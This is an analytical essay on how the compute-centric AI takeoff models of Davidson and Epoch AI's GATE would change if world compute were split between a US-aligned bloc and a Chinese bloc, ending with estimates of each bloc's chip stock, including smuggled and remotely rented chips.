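# Splitting world compute between a US-aligned and a Chinese bloc in models of AI takeoff

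## What compute-based takeoff models calculate and why the division of the world matters

Compute-based takeoff models, a branch of growth economics, forecast the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) from the amount of computing power, or compute, used to build and run it. In these models, investors pay for chips and research, which make AI systems more capable. The systems then take over more of the economy's work, and part of the extra output pays for more chips and research. Two such models are publicly documented in enough detail for others to rework them. Tom Davidson built the Full Takeoff Model for the American funder Open Philanthropy and explained it in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). The research institute Epoch AI released the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, which Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025) describe in *GATE*.

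Both models represent the world as a single unit, with one stock of chips, one research effort and one economic output. In reality, the chips are in rival countries, and the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, are organising separate alliances. If the world's chips form two stocks that grow at different rates, how fast the most advanced AI improves might depend on the larger stock, or it might still depend on the sum. Nobody appears to have published a two-bloc version of either model, so anyone who wants an answer has to derive it from the one-world equations.

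### What developers use compute for

A modern AI system is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, chips process a very large amount of data and gradually adjust the parameters to improve the network's output. Running the trained network to answer a question or perform a task is called inference. Both training and inference consist of arithmetic, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Nvidia's H100 chip, the usual reference for comparing chips, performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, or 3 × 10^22 in a year.

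Training is a fixed cost, because once a developer has the parameters, it can copy them to any number of machines without retraining. Inference uses compute every time the model runs. A network that computes for longer on a problem, or tries many answers and keeps the best, can match one with more training. Erdil and colleagues assume that 10 to 100 times more inference compute can replace about 10 times more training compute, up to a limit beyond which only a bigger training run helps.

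Research is the third use, and a large one. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only some $500 million paid for the final training runs of models it released. The rest went on experiments, on generating artificial training data and on models that never came out. Two much smaller Chinese companies show a similar pattern, with final runs taking about 23% of such spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. By 2025 OpenAI was dividing its compute about evenly between research and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If the 10% figure still held that year, the final runs took something like a twentieth of one company's compute. (These are shares of money. Final runs keep chips busier than experiments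 do, so their share of the arithmetic is probably somewhat higher.)

### Effective compute

Counting operations alone understates progress, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer of them. The models therefore use effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency. Software efficiency, written S, is how much one operation achieves with current algorithms relative to those of a base year. If training with 2025 methods takes a tenth of the operations that 2020 methods needed for the same performance, S is 10 on a 2020 base. Erdil and colleagues review studies of image recognition and language, which find that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves every 8 to 16 months.

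Both models represent AI capability with a single number, effective compute, mostly because of scaling laws, the finding that simple functions of compute, network size and quantity of data predict a language model's performance rather well. In the longer history of AI research, general methods that use more computation have also tended to beat methods that encode human expertise. The unit is convenient too, since money, chips and algorithms can all be converted into it. Both models then assume that each level of effective compute lets AI do a certain share of human work. Davidson's best guess is that a training run of 10^32 FLOP, using 2020 algorithms, would give AI able to perform 20% of cognitive tasks, and that 10^36 would give AI able to perform all of them. These thresholds are the most uncertain numbers in the models. GATE, for example, lets users set the threshold for full automation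 anywhere from 10^33 to 10^41.

The single number also omits data shortages and training steps that have to happen one after another however many chips are available. It also merges two kinds of algorithmic progress. Erdil and colleagues give the example of distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. Distillation greatly reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability but does much less to create a new one. Merging the two is a tolerable simplification in a model that treats the world as a single bloc, but it matters more with two blocs, because the one behind can copy what the leader has achieved with a fraction of the compute. Effective compute is therefore a better guide to the leader's capabilities than to how far behind the follower is.

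### Takeoff and the largest training run

Takeoff is the transition from AI that could automate a modest share of cognitive work to AI that could automate all of it. Davidson puts the start at 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and admits that the figure is fairly arbitrary. AI "could automate" a task if switching to it would be profitable and feasible within a year, and if there were enough chips to run as many copies as the work requires.

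The length of takeoff is then roughly a distance divided by a speed. The distance is the ratio between the two training thresholds, 10,000 in Davidson's best guess, or four orders of magnitude (an order of magnitude, OOM, is a factor of ten). The speed is the growth rate of effective compute in the largest training run anywhere. That run sets the capability frontier in these models, and its growth rate is the frontier speed. Davidson obtains its size by multiplying three things:

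effective compute in the largest run = software efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent on the run

A small example shows how they combine. At about $30,000 for an H100, a dollar of chips yields roughly 10^18 operations a year. A developer that trains for a year on $100 million worth of chips at full speed performs 10^26 operations, and with S at 1 that is also its effective compute. Now let software become three times as efficient and chips twice as cheap per operation, and let the developer spend five times as much. The run grows by 3 × 2 × 5 = 30 times, to 3 × 10^27. In orders of magnitude the gains add up instead of multiplying: 0.48 + 0.30 + 0.70 = 1.48. If all this took two years, the frontier speed was 0.74 OOM a year, and a gap of four OOMs would take about five and a half years to cross. (Apart from the chip's price and performance, the figures are invented. The pace is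 not outlandish, though. Epoch AI finds that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which is 0.7 OOM before any gain in software.)

The speed of progress changes over time in both models. With human investment alone, Davidson's simple version gives a takeoff of about eight years. Progress quickens once AI systems do part of the research, and the full model gives five years on best-guess inputs. Across 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs, the median was 2.9 years, and it fell to 1.7 when Davidson lowered the median requirement for full automation to about 10^31 FLOP. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a mathematical summary on the model's website, gives a median of 3.6 years. These are scenarios more than forecasts. Epoch AI likewise advises against reading the other model's output as precise prediction in *GATE* (2025),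 a short announcement of that model, noting that on default settings the simulated world immediately puts 20% of its economic output into AI.

### One developer's run and the whole world's chips

The difficulty lies in the third factor. Davidson breaks down the money spent on the largest run into global spending on compute times the run fraction, which is the fraction of global compute that goes into that run. The run fraction can be calculated for any group of chips, and Davidson calculates it for all the chips on Earth. But a single developer trains the most advanced system, inside some jurisdiction, with the chips it can buy or rent. GATE's starting values also combine one developer's run with worldwide hardware. Erdil and colleagues take the initial size of the largest run from Google DeepMind's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the initial supply of compute for running AI from estimates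 of all the AI hardware in the world.

The largest training run on record with Epoch AI used about a thousandth of the computation the world's AI chips could perform in a year. That run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the chips in operation at the end of 2025 at around 16 million H100 equivalents, which at full speed could perform about 5 × 10^29 operations in a year. OpenAI, probably the largest user among AI developers, had 10% to 15% of the operating chips for all its purposes, and the five developers with the most chips together probably had less than half.

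On those figures, a developer can expand its training runs faster than the world total grows by outbidding other users of chips, but not for long. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's tripled. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two leading developers start with 20% of world compute and quadruple their stock each year while the total triples. They double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow little faster than the supply of chips. Davidson's model includes the same limit. The run fraction triples each year until it reaches a cap, and the frontier speed in the simple version then drops from about 0.7 to about 0.4 OOM a year.

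So the world's total compute limits the size of the largest training run, loosely today and more tightly later. Chips outside that run also matter, because they serve the customers whose payments finance the next one and run the AI systems that, in takeoff models, take over research. Adding up the world's chips is reasonable for all these purposes as long as chips, money and ideas can move to wherever someone will pay for them. If a border stops them, the leading developer is limited to its own bloc's chips.

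### The two blocs

Actual alliances are only a rough guide to where that border runs. Caixin Global's *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (2026) describes two. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure supplies of critical minerals, semiconductors and AI infrastructure. In July 2026 China brought 29 countries together in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Neither is yet a settled bloc, although the US government has reportedly warned countries that they cannot belong to both. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) draws the line elsewhere, comparing China with a "G7+" group.

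In what follows, the Chinese bloc means China plus any AI chips that Chinese companies hold abroad, and the US-aligned bloc means the United States and everyone else. Placing all other countries in the US-aligned bloc is an assumption, and a contestable one for some countries in the Gulf or Southeast Asia. It has little effect on the larger bloc's share but can greatly change the smaller bloc's. For example, if the United States held 80% of world compute, China 10% and other countries 10%, moving those other countries to the Chinese bloc would reduce the US-aligned share from 90% to 80% and double the Chinese share from 10% to 20%.

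Holding chips is also different from using them. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on and rent the rest from cloud companies. A Chinese developer could likewise rent chips from a Malaysian company. Under the definition above, those chips would belong to the US-aligned stock, and the rental would count as a transfer of compute to the Chinese bloc that a government might interrupt.

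### Three claims in one question

The claim that the frontier "follows the larger bloc" can mean three things. If Q is the world's compute stock and s is the leading bloc's share, the leading bloc holds sQ.

A split can lower the frontier's level, because the largest training run is limited by the larger bloc's stock of chips. If that bloc has 80% of the world's chips and devotes the same fraction of them to the run as an undivided world would, the run is 80% as large. That is a loss of about 0.1 OOM, or some ten weeks of progress at the half an OOM a year that Davidson's simple version averages. (This figure is derived from Davidson's formula with software held equal. Davidson does not report it.) The loss disappears if the developer raises the fraction of its bloc's chips used for the run from, say, 1% to 1.25%. A bloc's total may also be the wrong quantity to use, since a developer has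 to gather the chips for a run and connect them. A November 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the computing capacity of Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at about 7% of that of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The ratio between national totals may be different. An advantage in chips also does not translate directly into an advantage in AI models. Goujon and colleagues rate the G7+ as dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure but place the two sides at parity in AI models.

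A second meaning is that the frontier speeds up or slows down with the larger bloc's growth rate, whatever the other bloc does. Suppose the larger bloc has 80 units of compute and doubles them each year, while the smaller has 20 and triples them. After a year the world total has grown 2.2 times, from 100 to 220, but the frontier has only doubled if software stands still and run fractions stay equal and constant. A one-world model would overstate the frontier's growth until the smaller bloc overtakes the larger, about three and a half years in, and takes over the frontier. If both blocs had doubled, the larger bloc and the world total would have grown at the same rate, so nobody could tell from the data which of them the frontier was following.

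The last meaning is that the frontier's growth depends on the share s itself. For example, the leading bloc might hold 55% of all chips in one world and 90% in another, with every stock of chips doubling each year in both. If only the bloc's growth rate matters, the frontier moves equally fast in both worlds. If the share matters too, it moves faster in the second world, probably because of research. In both models, software improves faster when more research goes into it, and a bloc with 90% of the world's researchers and experimental chips can do more research. The size of this advantage depends on how many of the other bloc's ideas reach the leader anyway. It also depends on whether a smaller research effort leaves a bloc a fixed distance behind where it would have been (a level effect) or further behind each year (a growth effect).

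## How GATE and the Full Takeoff Model treat the world as one developer

Both models track a short list of quantities, with a rule for how each changes from year to year. GATE tracks seven, each as a single value for the whole world: the labour force, ordinary capital (buildings, machines and so on), the stock of AI chips, hardware efficiency, software efficiency, total effective compute and the size of the largest training run.

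By default, a *GATE* simulation starts in 2025 with $110 trillion of yearly output, 3.6 billion workers and $450 trillion of capital. The world spends $200 billion a year on computing hardware for AI, $100 billion on hardware research and $5 billion on software research. Users can change most of these figures but can't divide them between countries.

### The stock of chips

GATE measures the compute stock, Q, in operations per year. It follows this rule:

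change in Q per year = H × new chips (in dollars at list price) − 0.3 × Q

H is hardware efficiency, the number of operations a year that a dollar of chips provides. It starts at 10^18. The last term is depreciation. Erdil and colleagues base its 30% rate on the 18,688 graphics processors of the Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. At that rate, a stock that receives no new chips halves in about 2.3 years.

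Buying chips quickly costs more than buying them slowly, because a new chip factory takes about two years to start production and its suppliers can't expand overnight either. GATE represents this with a convex adjustment cost, meaning that each further chip bought in the same year costs more than the one before. Let x be the year's new chips as a fraction of the existing stock. Rearranging the published equation gives

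total cost ÷ list price = [(1 + a·x)^χ − 1] ÷ (χ·a·x)

with a = 2 years and χ = 4 by default. Adding half the existing stock in one year therefore costs 3.75 times the chips' list price, and adding as much again as already exists costs 10 times.

Only the ratio of new chips to old ones matters in this formula, so the cost depends on whose old chips are counted. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute and adds 50. With a single stock, the bill is 187.5 at a list price of 1 per unit. Now suppose a bloc with 80 units adds 30 of the 50 and a bloc with 20 units adds the other 20, each paying according to its own stock. The bill rises by about half, to about 284, because the smaller bloc is doubling its stock in a year. This two-bloc figure is derived from the equation; GATE itself does not divide the stock. Whether two separate costs are more realistic depends on where the bottleneck is. If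 both blocs are waiting for chips from the same factories, a single cost based on the world's total stock is more realistic.

One limit would still apply to the whole world if compute were split between two blocs, because they would share one atmosphere. GATE caps usable compute at about 2 × 10^38 operations a year, on the reasoning that chips would harm the environment if they gave off more than about 1% of the heat the Earth sheds.

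### Research on chips and algorithms

Hardware and software efficiency obey the same law, borrowed from economists' models of how research raises productivity:

yearly growth of efficiency = θ × efficiency^(−φ) × (research spending)^λ

The parallelisation exponent λ describes how strongly progress responds to research spending. At GATE's default of 0.14, doubling the research budget makes efficiency grow only 10% faster. The difficulty exponent φ describes how ideas become harder to find as efficiency rises. It is 0.32 for software and 0.077 for hardware, so each doubling of efficiency slows further growth by 20% for software and 5% for hardware. GATE also caps both kinds of efficiency, and growth falls to zero as efficiency approaches the caps.

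Research spending in this law covers the whole world. For hardware, Erdil and colleagues start from Intel's research spending of $17.5 billion and assume about 100 companies worldwide, with spending inversely proportional to rank, for a total of roughly $90 billion. The companies they cite include Taiwan's TSMC and the Dutch firm ASML as well as American ones. For software, they assume 50,000 AI researchers worldwide at $100,000 each. The law pools all this effort as though every laboratory had access to every other laboratory's results.

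The constant θ rests on the same assumption. Erdil and colleagues infer it from current growth, 70% a year for software and 27.5% for hardware, by solving for the θ that would produce that growth from world spending. If a bloc with 80% of that spending had achieved the 70% on its own, the software constant would have to be about 3% higher. The correction is small because λ is so low, but anyone who splits the budget has to decide whose research produced the growth before fitting the equation.

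*GATE* contains some conflicting numbers. A table gives the software λ as 0.0625 where the text has 0.14, and one heading puts software research at $10 billion instead of $5 billion. The published θ of 0.0307 can be reproduced only with 0.14 and $5 billion, so those are presumably the intended figures.

The returns to research, λ/φ, also depend on what counts as input. Erdil and colleagues assume about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency per doubling of research effort, but they also assume that effort grows much less than proportionally with spending, so the returns to spending are only 0.14/0.32, or about 0.44. Davidson also uses 1.25 for software, but with cumulative research spending as the input. The two models therefore disagree about how much spending improves software, even before it is split between blocs.

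A better algorithm raises the effective compute of every installed chip, while a better chip design helps only those who buy the new chips. If compute were split between two blocs, a leaked algorithm would therefore be unusually valuable, because the bloc that obtained it could raise the effective compute of all its chips at once.

### The training run and the tasks it automates

Total effective compute, C, is Q × S. Part of it goes to training and the rest runs AI systems that do useful work. The largest run, C_T, grows by whatever the world gives to training, D:

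change in C_T per year = D

So C_T is a running total of training compute, rather than the size of a single training run. Erdil and colleagues defend this by arguing that compute grows so fast that the latest additions dominate the sum. That seems fair for one developer, but a running total for the whole world treats all training as contributing to a single model.

By default, the largest run starts at 5 × 10^25 operations, and the world has 10^28 operations a year for running AI. If a twentieth of that supply went to training, the first year would add 5 × 10^26 and the run would grow elevenfold. If two rival developers each started with a run of the same size and split the new compute equally, each run would grow only sixfold. Over a longer period, if training takes a constant share of C and C grows at a steady rate, C_T ends up growing at that rate too. The frontier tracks the world total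 in GATE because the equations include nothing else that could determine it.

An automation function then converts the training run's effective compute into the share of the world's work that AI can do. This share starts at 10% and stays there until effective compute passes a threshold, then rises linearly with the logarithm of compute until it reaches 100% at 10^36.5. By default, this rise covers the last 55% of the distance, in orders of magnitude (OOMs), between the starting run and full automation. The threshold is therefore near 10^30.6, and each further OOM automates another 15% of tasks. Increasing inference compute by the maximum factor of 10^5 is equivalent to another 2.5 OOMs of training.

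This function also applies everywhere at once. When the largest training run passes the level needed for bookkeeping, for example, AI can do bookkeeping in every country, as long as there are enough chips to run it. With two blocs, each would have its own share of tasks that AI can do, and the follower's share would depend on whether it could rent or copy the leader's models.

### A single planner

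GATE has a single social planner instead of companies and governments. Each year, the planner divides world output among consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital, and divides compute between training and inference. These two splits involve five free choices. A computer searches for the best sequence of choices over 160 years, and the simulation typically reports the first 80 years.

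By "best", *GATE* means the sequence that maximises the discounted wellbeing of one representative household, or the sum over time of

e^(−(β − g)·t) × (c^(1−η) − 1) ÷ (1 − η)

where c is consumption per person. The discount rate β is 5% a year, g is population growth of 0.25%, and η, at 1.45, sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value to somebody who already has plenty. The planner can spend any dollar of the world's $110 trillion on AI. By default it can also move any worker whom AI displaces, anywhere, to any task that AI can't yet do.

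A planner with no rivals has no reason to train the same model twice, keep an algorithm secret or buy chips so that somebody else can't. One training run is enough if everybody may use the result. Two planners who don't share would each have to do their own run, using compute that could have done other work.

Erdil and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They list the omission of market structure and strategic behaviour as a limitation, and concede that using a planner may give the wrong pace of AI progress, since real laboratories compete instead of coordinating their investment for the common good. GATE can't represent a company that holds back a system or rushes one out because of a competitor. It also has no prices, wages or interest rates. Erdil and colleagues suggest adding competition among a few large firms in a later version, but they don't list rival countries.

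An optional setting called the R&D wedge is the closest the published version comes to a divided world. When turned on, it makes the planner underestimate what research achieves, by a factor of 8 unless the user changes it. The wedge reflects the fact that companies do too little research when they can't capture all its benefits. A bloc whose discoveries leak to a rival has a similar reason to do too little. The wedge is off by default, and the default results include 23% economic growth in 2027, a figure that Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* calls extremely unlikely to prove correct.

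### What the reviewers said

Epoch AI published outside reviews of GATE along with the model. One reviewer called the planner a reasonable starting point and said that, apart from the side effects of research, its choices would match the market's if markets were complete enough. The reviewer thought the most obvious next step was to add taxes, subsidies and other distortions, and noted that rivalry can raise investment as well as lower it. In a winner-take-all market, firms may overinvest early to secure a monopoly later. Two blocs in a race might do the same, in which case the planner's path would understate their spending, even though each bloc would have less to spend than the planner.

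Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, was harsher in *Comments from Ryan*. He objected that GATE in effect ignores AI systems that do research faster or better than people, and said that even its 95th-percentile scenario looked much less aggressive than his median. A narrower complaint matters more for dividing the world into blocs. GATE splits compute between training and inference and has no category for research experiments, which Greenblatt thought used more compute than either.

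These objections make GATE's numbers doubtful, but they matter less for a two-bloc exercise. Epoch AI recommends the model for studying broad qualitative dynamics, and which stock of chips the frontier depends on is a qualitative question. GATE's omission of experiments is a bigger problem, because a shortage of chips would slow research partly by limiting experiments.

### Davidson's four factors

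The Full Takeoff Model has no planner. Davidson sets rules for how fast people increase each kind of spending and lets AI speed things up from there. With the money term broken into its two parts, the central equation is

largest run = software efficiency × operations per dollar × world spending on compute × run fraction

The Full Takeoff Model's growth assumptions change at a point Davidson calls "wake up", when AI could automate about 6% of tasks and investors recognise its value. From then on, world spending on compute doubles every three years. Research labour for software grows 25% a year, so with returns of 1.25, software efficiency grows 31% a year. Operations per dollar double about every three years at first and faster later. The model assumes for simplicity that the whole world wakes up on the same day, which is unlikely with rival governments.

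Wake-up also starts the run fraction's yearly tripling towards its cap. Davidson judged in 2023 that developers had room to raise it by 3 to 4 OOMs, and that the room would shrink to 1 or 2 by 2030. In the simple version of the model, raising the fraction supplies one of the four OOMs that takeoff has to cross. The other three have to come from better software, better chips and more spending, at about 0.4 OOM a year. In the full model, the largest run takes around 10% of the world's compute a few years after wake-up. (The tripling is a little uncertain. Davidson also writes the rate as 72%, which in the continuous growth rates used elsewhere in the same work is close to a doubling. A tripling would add 0.48 OOM a year and 72% adds 0.31. The fall in frontier speed from about 0.7 to 0.4 once the fraction stops rising fits the smaller figure.)

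### From eight years to three

Davidson's successive estimates of takeoff show how much the model's results depend on pooling the world's compute. The simple model estimates eight years. The full model adds bottlenecks, which lengthen takeoff to about twelve years without automation. Letting AI systems do part of the research and production cuts that to five. Drawing the inputs at random lowers the median to about four years. Large gaps don't fit with low requirements for full automation, so the typical gap shrinks from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude. Allowing for the chance that AI research is easier to automate than other work lowers the median to about three years. The middle 80% of simulations range from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

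The large step is from twelve years to five. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* uses three production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research, each combining capital, labour and effective compute. When AI can do half of research tasks, people concentrate on the other half and progress at least doubles. It can speed up several times more with enough chips to run a great many AI researchers. After wake-up, the share of the world's compute that runs AI systems for software research climbs quickly to about 20%. In a model with two blocs, this feedback would have to be calculated separately for each bloc, with fewer chips in each.

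These durations are partly out of date, because AI has progressed faster than the 2023 inputs assumed. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, a later reworking of the model, has effective compute growing about twelvefold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in the original. At twelvefold, growth of four orders of magnitude takes 3.7 years without any acceleration from AI. The update keeps the structure of the equations and still treats the world as one developer.

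Davidson also ranked the inputs by how much the results change when each moves from a cautious value to an aggressive one. The compute needed for full automation came first and the size of the gap second. Both describe the technology and would be the same for any number of blocs. The parallelisation penalty came third. It determines how much faster research goes if the effort doubles, and therefore how much slower it goes for a bloc with only part of the world's effort, so it is the highest-ranked input that matters for a split. The ranking is rough, and Epoch AI, which programmed the model, calls the sensitivity analysis "superficial" in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

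Davidson's model does not include the number of competing developers as an input. The longer *Takeoff speeds report* that accompanies his summary treats it as a consequence of takeoff speed. A fast takeoff leaves less time for AI progress to spread around the world, so fewer actors matter and one of them is more likely to gain a decisive advantage. The equations include no effect of the number of actors on the speed of takeoff. Davidson admits that the model doesn't represent anybody's incentives to invest and relies on "hacky assumptions" about spending before and after wake-up.

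### What a two-bloc version has to replace

The table lists the quantities that a two-bloc model would need to represent separately for each bloc. Subscript 1 marks the US-aligned bloc and 2 the Chinese bloc, and σ is the spillover, the fraction of one bloc's research that also advances the other. The last column is derived here from the published equations; neither Davidson nor Erdil and colleagues propose it.

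| Variable | One-world form | Two-bloc replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Output, Y | One world budget, $110 trillion at the start in GATE | Y₁ and Y₂, each paying for its own bloc's chips and research, plus any investment across the border |
| Compute stock, Q | New chips minus 30% depreciation | Q₁ and Q₂ with separate purchases, plus chips sold, rented or smuggled between them |
| Adjustment cost (GATE) | Depends on new chips relative to the world stock | Depends on each bloc's own stock, or on a shared queue at the same factories |
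| Hardware efficiency, H | One number of operations per dollar for all buyers | H₁ and H₂, equal only if both can buy the same chips at the same price |
| Hardware research | One budget, $100 billion a year in GATE | Two budgets, each with σ times the other's added |
| Software efficiency, S | One level, raised by all research everywhere | S₁ and S₂, each raised by its own research and σ times the other's |
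| Research constant, θ | Fitted to world spending and frontier growth | Fitted again, after deciding whose research produced the growth |
| Largest training run | One run, fed by the world's training compute | Two runs, the larger of which is the frontier |
| Run fraction (Davidson) | Share of world compute, with one cap | Share of each bloc's own compute, with two caps |
| Automated tasks, f | One share for all countries | f₁ and f₂, plus whatever access each has to the other's models |
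| Wake-up (Davidson) | One date | Two dates, the second possibly triggered by the first |
| Decision-maker | One planner (GATE) or one set of spending rules (Davidson) | Two, each able to react to the other |

Replacing only the rows about chips would affect the two models differently. Suppose a bloc loses half of its chips overnight but keeps its research budget. In GATE, its effective compute halves, but software efficiency keeps growing at the same rate because money is the only input to software research. Research slows only later, when lower output leaves less to spend on it. In Davidson's model, software research needs physical compute for experiments and effective compute for AI researchers, so software progress slows immediately. It slows more if people can't make up for the missing experiments.

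The available spending figures favour Davidson here. GATE's $5 billion for the world's software research is a wage bill, and Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI alone spent about as much on research and development compute in 2024. A two-bloc version of GATE that divided the chips but still modelled software research as spending would therefore miss much of how a chip shortage affects a laboratory.

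## How large the two compute stocks are and how fast they grow

A two-bloc model needs starting values and growth rates for the US-aligned compute stock, Q₁, and the Chinese one, Q₂. Published estimates of China's share of world AI compute range from 5% to 15%. Most of that spread comes from different rules for deciding which country a chip belongs to.

### Four ways to assign a chip

Suppose an American cloud company owns a data center in Malaysia and rents all of it to a Chinese developer. The chips count as Malaysian by location, American by ownership, and Chinese by use. They also count as American by legal control (which government could cut the user off), because US export rules can apply to Nvidia's chips abroad.

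The lowest figure for China comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which counts compute by owner. It estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. Epoch AI estimates each chipmaker's sales and divides them among buyers using financial disclosures, capital spending and analysts' estimates. Google alone owned about 25%, or some 5 million H100 equivalents, which implies a world total of about 20 million. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

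An earlier count by location gave a much higher number. In Epoch AI's list of large chip clusters, the United States had about three-quarters of the computing performance in May 2025 and China had 15%. The paper behind the list, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), warns that a cluster's location doesn't determine who uses it, because many clusters are available through the cloud. The list also covers perhaps only 10% to 20% of the world total, according to *US vs China*, a website that reuses the data. By the website's count, the list held 850,000 H100 equivalents for the United States and 110,000 for China in March 2025. That ratio is nearly 8 to 1, compared with 5 to 1 in the May figures, so it evidently depends a good deal on which clusters are counted. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds, because the list includes only verified systems and China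 discloses little about its computing infrastructure.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises the October 2026 results of a newer count by location, which uses customs records and domestic production instead of a list of known sites. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. If every other country is counted in the US-aligned bloc, the split is about 90 to 10. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) also gives the United States a nine-to-one advantage over China.

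The most detailed estimate of the compute Chinese companies use is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which inventories every route by which they get access to chips. Its total is 2.8 million H100 equivalents, or about 14% of 20 million. A companion article estimated the total from the compute that Chinese models need for training and serving customers, and got nearly the same number.

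| Route | Median, H100 equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.35 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Remote access to chips abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

### From 5% to 14%

The ownership count and the inventory largely agree once they cover the same chips. Legal imports plus Huawei's chips, which are roughly what Epoch AI includes in its Chinese category, come to 1.16 million in ChinaTalk's inventory, or 5.8% of the world total. Adding about 204,000 from smaller Chinese makers such as Alibaba's T-Head and Cambricon raises the share to 6.8%. Smuggled chips take it to 9.1%, and chips used remotely take it to 14.2%. (These steps are derived from the inventory. ChinaTalk gives only the total as a share.)

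All these figures count chips sold, without subtracting chips that have failed. Only about 16 million H100 equivalents were operating at the end of 2025. Dividing 2 million Chinese chips sold by 16 million chips operating would raise China's share from 10% to 12.5% only because it mixes the two counts.

A ChinaTalk reader cited a government speech that put China's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOP per second at the end of 2025 (a petaFLOP is 10^15 operations). If an H100 performs 10^15 operations a second, that is about 1.6 million H100 equivalents, fairly close to the 1.8 million that the inventory places inside China. The reader didn't specify the numerical precision of the operations. If the officials were counting 8-bit operations, which an H100 performs about twice as fast, the figure would be only 0.8 million.

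### Smuggled chips

Smuggled chips are the least certain part of the stock inside China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total smuggled through 2025 at 660,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about 3% of world compute and a third of China's.

Epoch AI estimates chip smuggling into China in two ways. The first starts with indictments and press investigations, which together allege the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch discounts this total for allegations that may be false, then scales it up on the assumption that only about a quarter of smuggling is detected. The second method multiplies the number of Chinese dealers in banned chips by the volume each handles, and adds an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers. The first method gives 530,000 H100 equivalents and the second gives 700,000. The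 agreement is encouraging, but some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence, and a detection rate of 10% or 80% would be hard to rule out.

A single criminal case raised ChinaTalk's median estimate of smuggling for 2025 alone from 240,000 to 312,000, after prosecutors accused Supermicro employees of diverting about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's estimate for that year is higher, at 480,000, mainly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the smuggled chips were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation.

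In trade statistics for 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the Supermicro case's ratio of roughly 56,000 H100 equivalents per billion dollars, that would be about 170,000 H100 equivalents through Malaysia alone, a quarter of Epoch AI's total. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary in Fortune, puts the value of restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese hands at $10 billion, which would be about 560,000 H100 equivalents at the same ratio.

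A two-bloc model should count smuggled chips in the Chinese stock because they are physically in China and the US government can't recall them. They may provide less usable compute than the same number of legally bought chips, since Nvidia won't service large clusters of them. Replacing ChinaTalk's smuggling figure with Epoch AI's raises the stock inside China from 1.8 million to about 2.0 million.

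### Rented chips and the November 2026 rule

Remote access is the largest item in ChinaTalk's inventory and the hardest to measure. The estimate comes from a simulation that assigns a range of sizes to known projects, especially a ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia, and then applies a multiplier to account for undiscovered deals. The four largest American cloud companies would not tell ChinaTalk what share of their capacity serves customers based in China.

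In April 2026, Epoch AI described such rentals as generally permitted under US export controls, apart from some restrictions on users and purposes. But since 19 November 2026, a Commerce Department rule has required a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026).

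The rule strengthens the case for leaving rented chips in the US-aligned stock, since the US government can now refuse the licence. If T is the compute transferred by rental, then

usable Chinese compute = Q₂ + T

usable US-aligned compute = Q₁ − T

At the end of 2025, T was about 1 million H100 equivalents, so the Chinese bloc used about 15% of the world's compute while holding 10%. Less than a month before the rule took effect, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) relayed a South China Morning Post forecast that T would grow from 1 million in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That growth is hard to reconcile with the new rule, but T probably won't fall to zero soon. ChinaTalk found earlier controls on remote access "weak-to-nonexistent", and a licence requirement works only if somebody checks who the customers are.

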